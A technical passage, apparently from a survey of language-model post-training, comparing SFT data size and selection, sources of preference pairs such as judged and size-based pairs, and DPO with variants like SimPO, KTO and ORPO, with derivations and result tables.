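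In a test on 300 prompts, human raters preferred the resulting model, LIMA, to one trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. They judged its responses at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues explained this with the **superficial alignment hypothesis**, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

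LIMA tested data quantity and quality by fine-tuning a 7B model and having ChatGPT grade its responses. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold brought no improvement, but filtering the same source for quality raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. In a separate experiment, adding 30 conversations to LIMA's 1,000 training examples raised the share of excellent replies in extended dialogue from 45% to 76%.

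However, all of these results are judgements of how good a response looks, not scores on problems with known answers. *LIMIT* (2023) tried both kinds of test on two other base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B. Models trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples beat those trained on larger instruction datasets when GPT-4 was the judge, but lost to them on benchmarks such as MMLU. But a random sample of only 1,000 to 5,000 examples from the larger datasets did about as well on the benchmarks as the full sets, and combining 1,000 examples from those datasets with LIMA's 1,000 improved results on both kinds of test.

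Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) provide stronger evidence for large datasets in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples and found that scores in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning followed a power law, with each doubling of the data improving the score by about the same factor. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Lambert and colleagues likewise found that Tülu 3's average score kept rising as they used larger fractions of the mixture, with big gains on GSM8K. Only the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell.

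Research on reasoning has since revived the case for small datasets. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites several studies in which fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to bring out reasoning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for the same number of training updates, many passes over a small set of long reasoning examples clearly beat fewer passes over a larger set, though nobody has yet explained why.

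For Rufus-Air, Chang and colleagues made three passes over nine million examples. The training loss kept falling, but benchmark scores levelled off during the first pass. This suggests that well under 27 billion tokens of training would have been enough for the tests they tracked. It does not contradict the repetition result, because they did not try a smaller dataset with more passes.

Part of the dispute is about what "enough" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the question precise by asking how much information it takes to get a given score out of a model. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ, for a model with weights θ, as

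C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

P is a computer program that can use the model's weights freely. It may also contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights, all of which count towards its length. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the shortest program found gives only an upper limit on it.

For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, a program of 4,358 bits, about the length of a short paragraph, reached 72.2% on GSM8K. Before adaptation, the models in the study had scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, but much longer ones hardly improved on that. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, the GSM8K score levelled off only at about 6 gigabytes. A little information therefore produces most of a base model's improvement, but the last few points can take far more.

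This largely reconciles the two sides. LIMA's supporters are right that a base model needs few examples to become a usable assistant. The teams behind large mixtures are competing for the remaining points on a dozen or more skills at once, and more data does help with that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that after full post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. However, they point out that both model families' post-training data included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of this effect.

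Current mixtures tend to be large. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT runs of about 47 billion tokens for a model that answers directly and 167 billion for one that reasons first. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) combines a large mixture with a smaller, selected one. Its first phase uses about 2.9 million examples, most of them from Olmo 3's Think data. Its second uses 512,000 examples chosen according to feedback, which gave an average score 1.5 points higher than the same number chosen at random.

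### Choosing examples automatically

LIMA used hand-picked examples, which is impractical for a pool of millions, and automatic selection methods have a poor record. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) found that popular methods often did not consistently beat a random sample, and that selection could cost more than training on the full dataset. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reached a similar conclusion on two datasets of about a million examples each, and found that variety mattered more than quality.

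Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, found one selection method that worked, called RDS+. They collected all 5.8 million examples from the sources of the Tülu 2 mixture. RDS+ runs each example through a language model and turns the model's internal activity into a list of numbers. It does the same for a few sample questions from each target test, then picks the training examples whose numbers are most similar, taking turns between the tests. Llama 2 7B scored an average of 50.8 when trained on 326,000 examples chosen this way, compared with 50.9 when trained on the full pool. Training on more than a million selected examples gave better results than the full pool.

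Ivison and colleagues also compared RDS+, which selects training data using sample questions from the target tests, with Tülu 3's own mixture. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same number of examples from each. RDS+ averaged 76.1 over seven tests, the official mixture 73.3, and a random sample from the unfiltered pool 74.6. The choice of tests put the official mixture at a disadvantage. RDS+ had sample questions for all seven, and they did not include IFEval, MATH or safety, three of the areas that the official mixture was built to improve. When Ivison and colleagues selected data with questions from Arena-Hard instead, the average fell to 67.3, although the chat score rose.

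One model can select training data for another. Ivison and colleagues found that smaller models, including some from other model families, also selected good data for Llama 2 7B, and that using larger models for selection brought no further gain.

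## Where preference pairs come from

Most recipes follow SFT with preference tuning on pairs of responses. Paying people to compare responses is slow and expensive, so open recipes usually use a judge model instead. Since 2025, some teams have dropped the judge for part or all of their data and assumed that a large model's response is better than a small model's.

### The UltraFeedback pipeline

Most judged datasets follow the pipeline in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which also supplied Zephyr's pairs. It works as follows:

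1. Collect prompts. Cui and colleagues took 63,967 from six public datasets.
2. Get four responses to each prompt. They picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to weak models such as Alpaca 7B.
3. Have a judge rate the responses. GPT-4 saw all four together and rated each from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving a reason for each score.
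4. Average each response's four ratings and form a pair as for Zephyr, with the top response chosen and a random other one rejected.

The original paper used the ratings to train a reward model. Other teams later reduced the ratings to pairs so that they could use the data for DPO.

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue, in no more than three sentences." The ratings below are invented.

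| Response | Instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three clear sentences | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| B: a fuller explanation in six sentences | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.50 |
| C: three sentences saying that the sky reflects the sea | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.75 |
| D: a long, confused paragraph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.75 |

A is the chosen response, and B, C and D are equally likely to be the rejected one. If B is rejected, training favours keeping to the length limit, even though B is more helpful than A. If C is rejected, training mainly favours accuracy. The finished pair doesn't include the ratings, so standard DPO treats A over B (a rating gap of 0.25) the same as A over D (a gap of 3).

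If the good responses all came from one model, training could pick up that model's style instead of its quality. Cui and colleagues therefore included strong and weak models from the same series in their mixed pool, so that similar styles would appear in both good and bad responses.

### Tülu 3's pairs

The Tülu 3 team kept this pipeline but updated the pool of models and used GPT-4o as the judge. They also added on-policy pairs, in which one response comes from the model they were about to train, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, and the other from a different model.

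The final mix has 271,409 pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model. Only 19,444 of the 8B pairs (7%) are labelled as on-policy.

About 20,000 more pairs, used only at the 8B size, didn't need a judge. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, for example by allowing more words. The response to the rewritten prompt became the rejected response to the original prompt, because it broke the original constraint. These pairs clearly raised the IFEval score.

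The team tested several parts of the pipeline, mostly on the 8B model:

- **Unique prompts.** Scores rose as the number of different prompts grew. Reusing prompts did not have the same effect. The team expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by combining its existing responses in new ways, but the average score hardly changed, and scores on DROP, GSM8K and AlpacaEval fell slightly.
- **New prompts.** Prompts that the model had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones. The best mix contained both.
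- **On-policy responses.** With prompts from the same source, including the model's own responses gave a higher average than using only other models' responses.
- **Choice of judge.** Five judges rated the same responses to 10,000 prompts. The resulting models averaged between 56.6 (Llama 3.1 70B as judge) and 57.3 (GPT-4o). Llama 3.1 405B came within 0.1 points of GPT-4o, so an open-weight judge would have done about as well.

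Tülu 3's best preference mix beat the original UltraFeedback data by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 points at 70B. The team suggested that UltraFeedback helped the 70B model less because most of the dataset's responses came from weaker models. This explanation assumes that a model needs to train on responses better than its own, and later experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

### The delta learning hypothesis

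Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. They write μ(x, y) for the quality of response y to prompt x. The hypothesis is that there are natural preference pairs, with μ(x, chosen) > μ(x, rejected), for which both of the following are true:

- The chosen response is no better than what the model can already write, so SFT on it does not help.
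- Preference tuning on the pair still improves the model, beyond the quality of the chosen response.

The simplest test defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. The model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, wrote 5.9 headings on average.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |
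| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |

SFT moved the model towards using three headings. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, far past anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. The result supports the hypothesis, but DPO could exaggerate an unwanted difference in the same way.

The next tests used real differences in quality. Geng and colleagues removed all UltraFeedback responses written by models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better, then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 8B model's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. In another test, they trained the 8B model to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model. Its average score rose by only 0.4 points, which could be noise, although reversing the pairs lowered it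 by 0.7.

The strongest evidence comes from a full-scale comparison with Tülu 3. It used the same 8B SFT checkpoint and prompts as Tülu 3, but every chosen response came from one small model and every rejected response came from a smaller model in the same family. No judge compared the responses, so in some pairs the rejected response was the better one.

| Preference data | Average of eleven tests |
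|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 8B SFT) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | 63.0 |

The best of these size-based datasets matched Tülu 3's preference dataset, for which the GPT-4o ratings alone had cost about $10,000. GPT-4o's ratings of the new pairs agreed with the size rule 80.5% of the time.

Not every gain took the SFT checkpoint past the model that wrote the chosen responses. Qwen 2.5 3B had about the same average as the checkpoint, but it scored 63.1 on MATH against the checkpoint's 31.2, so the checkpoint's rise to 42.6 on that test could be ordinary learning from a better model. GSM8K gives clearer evidence of a gain beyond the source model, because Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 and the checkpoint 76.0, yet training on the Llama pairs raised the checkpoint's score to 81.5.

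Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the gap in GPT-4o's ratings grew to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen response still mattered when that response was much worse than the trained model's own. Training on two of the pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the model worse. The probability of both responses fell during this training, and the authors suspect the model was unlearning good behaviour.

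They also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's parameters and the ideal ones, so that 1 is perfect. The student has α₀, and the teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels have α_c and α_r. With enough parameters and the right amount of training, the student very probably improves if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · s

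Here s measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. With α₀ = 0.6, α_c = 0.3 and α_r = 0.2, both teachers are much worse than the student, but the student still improves if s is below about 0.107. In a model with many parameters, s is usually close to zero, because unrelated errors rarely point the same way.

The recipe also worked on a second model, OLMo 2 7B SFT, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for OLMo 2's own judged pairs. However, OLMo 2's SFT data were almost the same as Tülu 3's, so this is a fairly weak test of whether the method carries over.

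### Size-based pairs in Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues used the method for Olmo 3 Think partly because few open models write out their reasoning, which makes it hard to assemble a varied pool of models. Qwen3 32B generated the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. A 7B development model started with an average score of 70.3. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered it to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

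Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same tests and was much stronger than the model in training, so this case doesn't quite match the hypothesis. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that Qwen's responses were still worse than the examples already used in the model's SFT. If so, a team with weaker SFT data might well benefit from more SFT on those responses.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, they first tried to modernise the judged pipeline with a better judge and better models.

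| Preference data | Average of nine tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 | 83.2 |
| OLMo 2's judged pairs | 55.5 | 84.5 |
| New judged pairs | 55.4 | 80.8 |
| New judged pairs, always including weak models | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 82.3 |
| Size-based pairs only | 57.6 | 78.6 |
| Size-based and improved judged pairs | 60.4 | 83.0 |

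The upgrade brought no gain, probably because nearly all the responses were now good and the pairs had little contrast. Making the rejected responses worse helped. In the sky example, this would mean always using D as the rejected response.

Combining both kinds of pair gave the best average score, but about two thirds of its lead over size-based pairs alone came from BigBench-Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The average gain on the other eight tests was about one point.

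Larger models also tend to write longer responses. To keep training from exaggerating this difference, Ettinger and colleagues limited it to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs. They also found that AlpacaEval scores stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, so they treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia. Training on pairs from two weak models, with s1-7B's answer preferred to s1-3B's, improved its mathematics about as much as training on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 whose answers a program or another model had checked. A larger gap between the two weak models improved mathematics, the subject of the training data, only a little more, but it also helped with science and code.

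Another result from Lee and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. They sorted one model's responses by whether the final answer was correct, then trained on all four combinations of right and wrong answers as the chosen and rejected responses. Every combination raised the mathematics score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But wrong answers presumably come with worse reasoning on average, so some of the gain may not come from a gap in quality.

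The Olmo 3 pairs have also been useful on a different base model. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes running DPO with 150,000 of the Think pairs on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. DPO made the model worse at first, and the team traced the problem to load balancing, a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly across the experts. The main expert changed for 54% of tokens during DPO with load balancing on, compared with 5% with it off. After the team turned it off, DPO raised the average score from 71.6 to 72.7.

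The side effect, a lower IFEval score, also carried over. In the same evaluation, the score fell by 4.4 points for Instella-MoE and by 4.6 points for Olmo 3 7B Think.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (October 2026) ran the broadest test in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They kept the prompts from the judged preference data for OLMo 2 1B but replaced the responses with ones from a single large model and a single small one. They did this with five pairs of models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. The table shows the average change in benchmark scores, in percentage points.

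| Model trained | Judged pairs | Size-based pairs, mean of five | Lowest and highest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +4.80 | −0.14 | −0.88, +0.67 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.15, +1.32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +0.32, +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | −1.02, +0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | −0.71, +0.80 |

The OLMo figures cover four tests and the others seven. Two more models were trained on only one size-based dataset, which prefers Qwen3 4B's responses to Qwen3 0.6B's. Qwen1.5 7B's score fell 2.99 points with this dataset but rose 1.14 with judged pairs, while Aya 23 8B's rose 0.76 with this dataset and 1.77 with judged pairs. These early runs may understate how well size-based pairs work, because Curci and colleagues later found that such pairs needed lower learning rates.

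Across the five models in the table, IFEval accounts for 38% to 81% of the shortfall. Size-based pairs also did worse than judged ones on IFEval in the Olmo 3 Instruct experiments and in both of the original comparisons. This makes sense because the judge rates instruction following directly, while a model's size is a poor guide to whether a particular response kept to a word limit.

Curci and colleagues blame differences in style between the two models. Suppose the large model uses some feature, such as bold type, in a share p_c of its responses and the small model in a share p_r. Guessing the chosen response from that feature alone then succeeds with probability

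½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

If one model writes all the chosen answers and uses bold type in 80% of them, and another writes all the rejected answers and uses it in 30%, then picking the answer with bold type, and guessing when both or neither have it, finds the chosen answer 75% of the time, however large the dataset. A model trained with DPO can therefore learn to use bold type instead of learning to write better answers. This shortcut is less reliable when the answers come from a varied pool of models, because the model that uses more bold type is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected.

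Their measurements fit this account. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs, but in only 55% of the judged pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had no length bias and still gave poor results. However, in one set of OLMo 2 pairs, a simple classifier could distinguish chosen from rejected mathematics answers fairly well from formatting alone.

They did not directly test whether removing these differences would restore the scores. Instead, they drew responses from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores, still without a judge. The average gain rose to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B, 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.54 for Qwen1.5 4B, but fell to 0.06 for Mistral 7B. Variety seems to help, but it did not make up for the lack of a judge.

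The study limits the delta learning hypothesis but does not refute it. The hypothesis is only that some weak pairs can improve a stronger model, and most of the chosen responses here came from models stronger than the one being trained. Of the 25 runs behind the table, 19 improved the model, though often only by a tiny amount. The results count against the broader claim that size-based pairs can generally replace judged ones. Only two of the 25 runs beat the judged data, both on Mistral 7B, which gained little from either kind of data.

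It is still unclear why the method worked better for Ai2. Training on pairs that preferred Qwen3 32B's responses to Qwen3 0.6B's raised Olmo 3 Instruct's average by 5.7 points, or 3.6 without AlpacaEval, which Curci and colleagues did not use. In their table, pairs from the same two models changed the five averages by between −0.14 and +0.67. The trained models, prompts and length limits all differed, and nobody has tested the effect of each difference separately. For a new base model, judged pairs from a varied pool are the safer choice, since they improved all seven models in the study.

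## Preference objectives: DPO and its rivals

Training on preference pairs requires an objective, the formula that training minimises. Most open recipes use DPO. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a simpler alternative to the older method behind InstructGPT, one that needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Researchers have since proposed dozens of variants, and most of the papers proposing them report an improvement.

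### From a reward to a loss

The derivation begins with the goal of the older method. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model in training gives to response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) the probability under the reference model, usually the SFT checkpoint. The reward r(x, y) is a number for how good the response is. The goal is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

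over responses that the model itself writes. The second term is a penalty for leaving the reference model. Its average, apart from the factor β, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by −β turns it into minimising the average of log( π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)) ). If the lower part of that fraction were a probability distribution, the whole average would be another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The lower part does not sum to 1 over all responses, but dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), fixes that and adds only a constant. The best possible model is therefore

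π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The best model is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up according to its reward. A large β keeps the model close to the reference. Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference model, and one has a reward 0.2 higher. The better response gets a probability of 55% with β = 1 and 88% with β = 0.1.

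Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

They then used the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that one response beats another is σ(r₁ − r₂). Here σ is the logistic function, and r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π*, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response wins, gives the DPO loss:

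L = −log σ( β · [ log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected ] )

Each log-ratio is log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ), so it is positive if training has made the response more likely.

Suppose the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −1. With β = 0.1, the quantity inside σ is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is 0.574, the loss is about 0.55. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69.

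Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the update depends on how badly the model orders the pair, so pairs it already separates well have little effect. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The derivation also shows why the reference model matters when a team uses another team's preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the responses came from the reference model. For responses from another source, they advised fine-tuning on the chosen responses first and using the result as the reference. That step is risky when the chosen responses are weaker than the model's own, because SFT on such responses lowered scores in the delta learning experiments.

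### β in different objectives

Some recipes use length-normalised DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on post-training, gives Liquid AI's LFM2 as an example. Take the same pair as before, with 200 tokens in the chosen response and 100 in the rejected one, and set β to 5:

5 × (2/200) − 5 × (−1/100) = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10

The loss is −log σ(0.10), or about 0.64. The model has changed by the same amount as in the first example, but the loss has fallen by only 0.05 from its starting value, compared with 0.14 there.

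Length normalisation in effect divides β by the number of tokens in the response, so the effect of a given β changes with response length. A β of 5 acts like an ordinary β of 0.025 on a chosen response of 200 tokens, and like 0.05 on a rejected response of 100 tokens. It acts like 0.1 only on responses of 50 tokens. Values of β from different objectives therefore cannot be compared.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

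DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one also differ by 3, so they give the same loss of 0.55, even though the chosen response is only 37% as likely as under the reference model. Researchers call this drop in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement. Lambert shows a run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the gap between chosen and rejected responses widened, even though the chosen ones could still lose probability.

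Pairs whose two responses are close in quality seem especially prone to it. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, 2026) split UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each, starting from a Llama 3 8B model. Chat scores fell as the gap narrowed.

The pairs with close ratings were still useful for SFT. Pang and colleagues ran DPO on pairs whose ratings differed by at least 0.5, then SFT on the chosen responses from the other 7,387 pairs. This gave better chat scores than DPO on all the pairs. Data that seems poor for one objective may therefore be fine for another, although these tests all relied on LLM judges.

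### SimPO, KTO and ORPO

The best-known variants each change a different part of DPO.

| Objective | How it scores a response | Reference model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Log-ratio to the reference | Yes | Pairs |
| SimPO | Average log-probability per token | No | Pairs |
| KTO | Log-ratio, less the model's average drift | Yes | Single responses marked good or bad |
| ORPO | Odds of the response | No | Pairs, with SFT in the same stage |

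SimPO removes the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, pointed out that a model generates text from its own probabilities, with no reference model involved, so a low DPO loss does not guarantee that it finds the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. After DPO, it did so for only about half of the training pairs, measured by average log-probability per token. SimPO trains on that average directly:

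L = −log σ( β · average for chosen − β · average for rejected − γ )

γ is a margin by which the chosen response has to win. Averaging over tokens also addresses length, since without it Meng and colleagues got longer, lower-quality responses. Length was already a known side effect of preference tuning, because Ivison and colleagues had found that DPO made Tülu 2's answers longer.

Meng and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B trained on the Zephyr data reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 21.5% with SimPO, compared with 15.1% with DPO. The two methods tied on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge. SimPO also saves memory because it needs no reference model, but Lambert notes that DPO users can cut peak memory by about half by computing the reference probabilities once and storing them.

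KTO needs only a label marking each response as desirable or undesirable, so a team could use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without collecting two answers to the same prompt. The loss compares a response's log-ratio with the model's average drift from the reference, and is lower when desirable responses are above that level and undesirable ones are below it. *KTO* (2024) reports results that match or beat those of pairwise methods, but also argues that no single loss is best in every setting.

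*ORPO* (2024) combines SFT and preference tuning in one stage by adding a preference term to the SFT loss on the chosen response. The term compares the odds of the chosen and rejected responses, p/(1 − p), where p is the response's typical probability per token. If p is 0.8 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 4 and 1, and the preference term is −log σ(log 4), or 0.22. A weight, λ, sets how much this term counts relative to the SFT loss.

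### DPO and PPO on the same data

The older method usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as its reinforcement learning algorithm. The model in training, known as the policy, generates responses to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. PPO then updates the policy in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a KL penalty. Generating new responses throughout training is slow, and PPO needs another model to estimate expected rewards. The advantage is that the policy learns from its current behaviour rather than from a fixed set of old responses.

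*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using the same preference pairs and the same starting model, Tülu 2 13B. PPO's average score was higher with all five preference datasets, by a mean of 0.7 points. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness.

The choice of preference data mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 versions of the data, although the lowest averages came mainly from a collapse in safety scores after training on Chatbot Arena votes. On UltraFeedback, the best dataset, PPO averaged 62.2, compared with 61.0 for DPO. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's average to 62.8, and most of that extra gain was on GSM8K.

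Ivison and colleagues then repeated the comparison on a second base model, Llama 3 8B, with the same settings, and PPO again outscored DPO. PPO scored 64.9 with a small reward model and 65.8 with a large one, compared with 64.1 for DPO. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite order, but the scores contradict it.

The effect of mixing extra mathematics and coding prompts into PPO training carried over much less well. The change lowered the average from 62.8 to 62.4 on the Llama 2 model, but from 65.8 to 58.9 on Llama 3, where reasoning fell by 20 points. A single bad run could explain a fall that large, but a team that had tested only on Llama 2 would have considered the change almost harmless.

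Lambert still thinks DPO can produce a solid model, but he expects the best DPO models to be slightly worse than the best from reinforcement learning, because DPO can learn only from the responses in its dataset. He thinks DPO works well in recipes such as Olmo 3's, which combine training data from many teacher models, and may help less in cleaner ones.

### Reward models and lineage

A learned reward model adds another component that may not fit a new base model. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran PPO on Tülu 3's 8B SFT checkpoint with 17 reward models, all of which used the checkpoint's tokenizer because mixing tokenizers is complicated.

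The starting checkpoint averaged 54.1 over nine tests, and Tülu 3's DPO model averaged 60.3. PPO reached about the same level as DPO with most of the decent reward models, and exceeded it with the best one. Within this group, accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly mattered, as reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results.

Lineage, the chain of checkpoints from which a model descends, did matter. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct were among the most accurate in the test, but they gave much worse results in PPO and often failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues tried a weaker KL penalty, but the problem remained. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on prompts from a different source than the ones used in PPO, but lineage had a stronger effect.

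Llama 3.1 Instruct and the Tülu 3 checkpoint share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their post-training. Sharing a base model was therefore not enough for a reward model to work well. A reward model from another family might do even worse, but the experiment did not include any.

The mismatch affects training more than selection. When reward models picked the best of 16 responses from the Tülu checkpoint, their RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. For PPO, Malik and colleagues recommend reusing the recipe of a good reward model instead of the finished model. Following that advice with a new base model means training a new reward model from the new SFT checkpoint. DPO avoids this step, since its reference model is normally that checkpoint.

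### Separating the objective from SFT

Papers that introduce a new objective often also change other things, including whether there is a separate SFT stage and how carefully the authors tune each rival. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tried to hold these constant in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*.

They first separated ORPO into its components. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, with UltraFeedback used for both SFT and preference tuning.

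| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.7% |
| ORPO in one stage, as designed | 14.8% |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% |

ORPO matched DPO when it was run after a separate SFT stage and the SFT term was removed from its loss. The one-stage version did far worse than DPO, mostly because of how it combined the SFT and preference terms. Adding an SFT stage did not help while the SFT term remained in the loss.

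Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight objectives after the same SFT stage. They gave every objective a β, including those designed without one, and tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. The table shows Arena-Hard scores for Llama 3.1 8B. The four less familiar names in it are other published variants.

| Pairwise objective | Score | Pointwise objective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
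| SimPO | 21.5 | APO-Zero | 17.3 |
| ORPO | 20.9 | Cal-DPO | 15.2 |
| IPO | 19.1 | NCA | 15.1 |
| DPO | 19.0 | ASFT | 13.5 |

IPO, a DPO variant that appears in several of these comparisons, trains the difference between the log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of letting it grow without limit.

A pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, while a pointwise loss pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down separately. All four pairwise objectives beat all four pointwise ones. Among the pairwise objectives, the uncertainty of about two points either way is too large to show whether SimPO or DPO is better.

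Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity by continuing to adjust the scores of pairs that the model already orders correctly. A pairwise loss does not change if both scores rise or fall by the same amount. This property also permits likelihood displacement, so it seems to have a drawback as well as a benefit.

Most of these results carried over to Mistral 7B, where every pairwise objective again beat every pointwise one, but the results on Llama 3.2 3B were mixed. On a simpler task, summarising Reddit posts, seven of the eight objectives won more than 90% of comparisons and the other won 87%. The choice of objective appears to matter most when the task is neither very easy nor very hard for the model.

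In the same experiments, with only 5% to 10% of the SFT data, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 dialogues, the models reached at least 95% of the AlpacaEval score they got with all of it. Small SFT datasets have always looked best for chat style, so this result may not extend to mathematics or code.

### One family at four sizes

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) did about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models, mostly on GSM8K problems. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers. The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K test questions.

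| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
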